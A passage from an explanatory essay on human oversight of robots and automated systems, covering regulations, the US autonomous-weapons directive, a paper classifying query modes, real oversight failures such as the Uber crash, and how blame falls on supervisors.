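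The same regulation removes machinery, which includes many robots, from the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to EU machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until it adds them, many robot makers won't know the exact wording of the oversight rule they will have to meet.

### Driver assistance

UN Regulation 171, which many countries apply to driver assistance, comes closer to naming query modes. It distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver confirms from those that the system starts while the driver watches and can override it, in effect holding a veto. The regulation took effect in 2024, and amendments in 2025 made system-initiated manoeuvres possible on motorways.

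Tesla also moved from confirmation to veto when it introduced lane changes that the driver doesn't have to confirm. The driver remains responsible for the driving in both modes, so the change removes a check without reducing the driver's responsibility.

### Weapons that wait and weapons that a person can stop

The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by what the operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, as in supervisor decision or confirmation. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but the operator can halt it, as with a veto. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human involvement once someone has activated it.

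All of them must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and situations, so the phrase does not require a particular query mode.

Officials describe the directive in conflicting ways. In War on the Rocks, people who worked on the 2023 update call it a myth that the directive requires a human in the loop for each use of force. But in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text supports the first account, because it sets up a senior review for autonomous weapons instead of banning them. The official may have meant "loop" to include the decision to deploy the weapon.

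The directive does require waiting in one situation, when a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended. The weapon must then break off or get further input before continuing, and a lack of reply doesn't count as permission.

Software can do most of the work of selecting a target even when a human formally makes the choice. For example, a program might pick one vehicle out of thousands and ask an officer to approve it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such targeting software should itself count as a weapon system. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the final decision but relied on the system's classification.

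These categories date from the directive's first version in 2012. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* expresses hope for tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones.

Other standards emphasise responsibility. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility". The Cove, an Australian Army site, quotes a NATO principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". Neither phrase specifies how much time or information the responsible person needs.

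### Three classes of human involvement

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, try to define human involvement more exactly. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. This imaginary computer can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. Here the human is the oracle. Chiodo and colleagues assume only that the developer can't supply the answer in advance, so the human may be wrong or inconsistent.

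A question counts as a "real query" if the answer can change which results are still possible. Being able to stop the machine does not count. This gives three classes:

- In trivial monitoring, the machine asks no real queries. The human can let it finish or stop it, but can't change its result.
- In endpoint action, the machine asks one real query and the answer becomes the result. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
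- In involved interaction, the machine asks several real queries, perhaps with no fixed limit, and works on the problem between them. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

For example, a route planner might offer the driver one route to accept or refuse, or several to choose from. In involved interaction, it might ask when the driver wants to arrive and who else is coming, then suggest taking the train instead.

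The boundaries are less clear in practice. Twenty yes-or-no questions could in theory become a single choice from a list of about a million routes, but no driver could use a list that long.

Chiodo and colleagues do not discuss the query modes of Petersen and von Stryk, but their definitions suggest these classes for a single decision:

| Query mode | Class |
|---|---|
| Supervisor decision | Endpoint action |
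| Confirmation with alternatives | Endpoint action |
| Confirmation with only "yes" or "no" | Trivial monitoring |
| Veto that only stops the action | Trivial monitoring |
| Veto that lets the supervisor pick another answer | Endpoint action |
| Autonomous answer | Trivial monitoring if someone can stop the robot, otherwise no human in the loop |

A yes-or-no confirmation and a simple veto fall into the same class, although a robot waits for an answer when it needs confirmation and goes ahead without one when the supervisor only has a veto. The classes model the supervisor as an oracle that always replies instantly, so they can't represent a supervisor who never replies. They also count stopping as producing no result, which makes sense for software assessing a loan but not for a car, which blocks the road if it stops in a junction.

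The class also depends on how much of the task one looks at. A mission with 40 confirmation queries can be classed as an involved interaction even if the supervisor approves every proposal without reading it.

A court may treat a decision as automated even if a human formally makes it. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, gave banks scores that they used to decide on loans. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice found that the banks relied on the scores so heavily that the scoring itself was an automated decision. EU data protection law generally prohibits such decisions if they significantly affect people, unless there is consent or another specific justification. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, an endpoint action had become trivial monitoring. A supervisor who approves every match from a security robot's face recognition could raise the same problem, even if the robot always waits for confirmation.

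Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because questions during the process show the human what the machine is doing. A credit system might ask whether an applicant's postcode is relevant. They acknowledge that more questions can cause fatigue and let biases accumulate, and they did not test the classes on people. For a supervisor with a dozen robots, the extra questions could easily do more harm than good.

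### How these arrangements fail

The paper sorts failures into five groups, which it bases on earlier research and on ethics consultations with more than 25 AI startups:

- The machine makes an error, such as misreading a sensor.
- The workflow gives the human too little time or power.
- The interface leaves out information or confuses the user.
- The human is tired, biased or afraid to intervene.
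- Outside pressures, such as bad laws or a poor safety culture, get in the way.

Several of these can combine, as they did in the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The alarm told staff "fire" without giving an exact location. French fire alarms don't call the fire brigade automatically, so someone had to check first, much as a supervisor does with a robot's confirmation query. An employee on his third day sent a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic. The fire brigade got the call more than 30 minutes after the first alarm.

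The failure when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 was closer to a failed veto. The operator in the driver's seat could brake or steer at any time, but the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept misclassifying what it had detected. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

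### Scapegoats and named approvers

The Uber operator faced criminal liability, but the company did not. Chiodo and colleagues link this to what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a faulty machine, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

The designer decides whether a robot waits before acting, how long the supervisor has to object and what the query shows. These choices strongly affect whether the supervisor can catch a mistake. But because the supervisor is the last person who could have prevented the harm, an investigation can easily stop at the supervisor's actions without examining the design. If the company escapes blame, it has less reason to improve the design. During the consultations, startup developers repeatedly said that a problem would be "human error" and therefore not their responsibility.

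Those who defend naming an approver reply that someone has to answer for each decision. If no one is named, the manufacturer, the buyer and the operator can blame one another. The official quoted by NOTUS places responsibility for the lawful use of AI with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

Sometimes the human is at fault. In 2025, two men allegedly carried guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground. The AI scanner had flagged them for a further check, but staff never used the metal-detecting wand on them. Frequent false alarms may have worn the staff down, however, so blaming them alone would leave part of the problem unsolved.

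Chiodo and colleagues argue that the trade-off between responsibility and explainability is unavoidable. Suppose a supervisor tells the rescue robot to skip a room, later approves a crossing and finally discards a sighting, and the team misses a victim. The log of questions and answers helps explain what happened, but each answer influenced the next question, so it is hard to tell which answer caused the failure. If the supervisor had only given a single approval at the end, their role would be clear, but the machine's reasoning might remain hidden.

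That is plausible, but the mathematics does not prove it, because the formal definitions do not measure responsibility or explainability. A developer could sometimes replay the robot's decisions with one of the supervisor's answers changed, but nobody could be sure how the supervisor would have answered later questions. A simple set-up makes it easy to name someone as responsible, but not necessarily the right person. The Uber case was trivial monitoring, which should make responsibility clear, yet Chiodo and colleagues find failures in all five groups.

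### A veto that expires unseen

Suppose the rescue robot proposes discarding its sighting of a warm shape and gives the supervisor 30 seconds to object. The supervisor is busy freeing another robot and never opens the query. The robot moves on, leaving behind what was in fact a person. The log records "no objection" under the supervisor's name.

The scapegoat argument is strong here, because the supervisor is named for being on duty, whether or not they agreed. With the average reply time of four minutes from the earlier calculation, about 88 per cent of these queries expire before the supervisor looks at them. Whoever chose the 30-second window could have calculated this in advance. The window would have to be about 12 minutes for the supervisor to see 95 per cent of queries in time.

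But a supervisor who muted questions about victims or left the screen without telling anyone shares the responsibility. If a supervisor studied the picture for 20 seconds and then let the time run out, that was almost the same as approving.

A useful log would therefore record when the query appeared, whether the supervisor opened it and how many other queries were waiting. It should also record who set the timer and who set the number of robots per supervisor. This would keep responsibility traceable, as defenders of a named approver want, but the person responsible may turn out to be a designer or commander.

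A court might still have to divide the blame. Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, so the courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, sometimes in proportion to how long each had exposed the worker. Critics say these rulings rested on public policy rather than legal principle.

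Robcases involving robots have no obvious equivalent to years of exposure, but supervisors' reply times could provide one. If a supervisor catches 70 per cent of the mistakes they see, about 56 per cent of all mistakes get through with a four-minute reply window, and about 92 per cent with a 30-second window. A court could use the difference to estimate how much risk the shorter window added, provided someone had measured how quickly supervisors reply.
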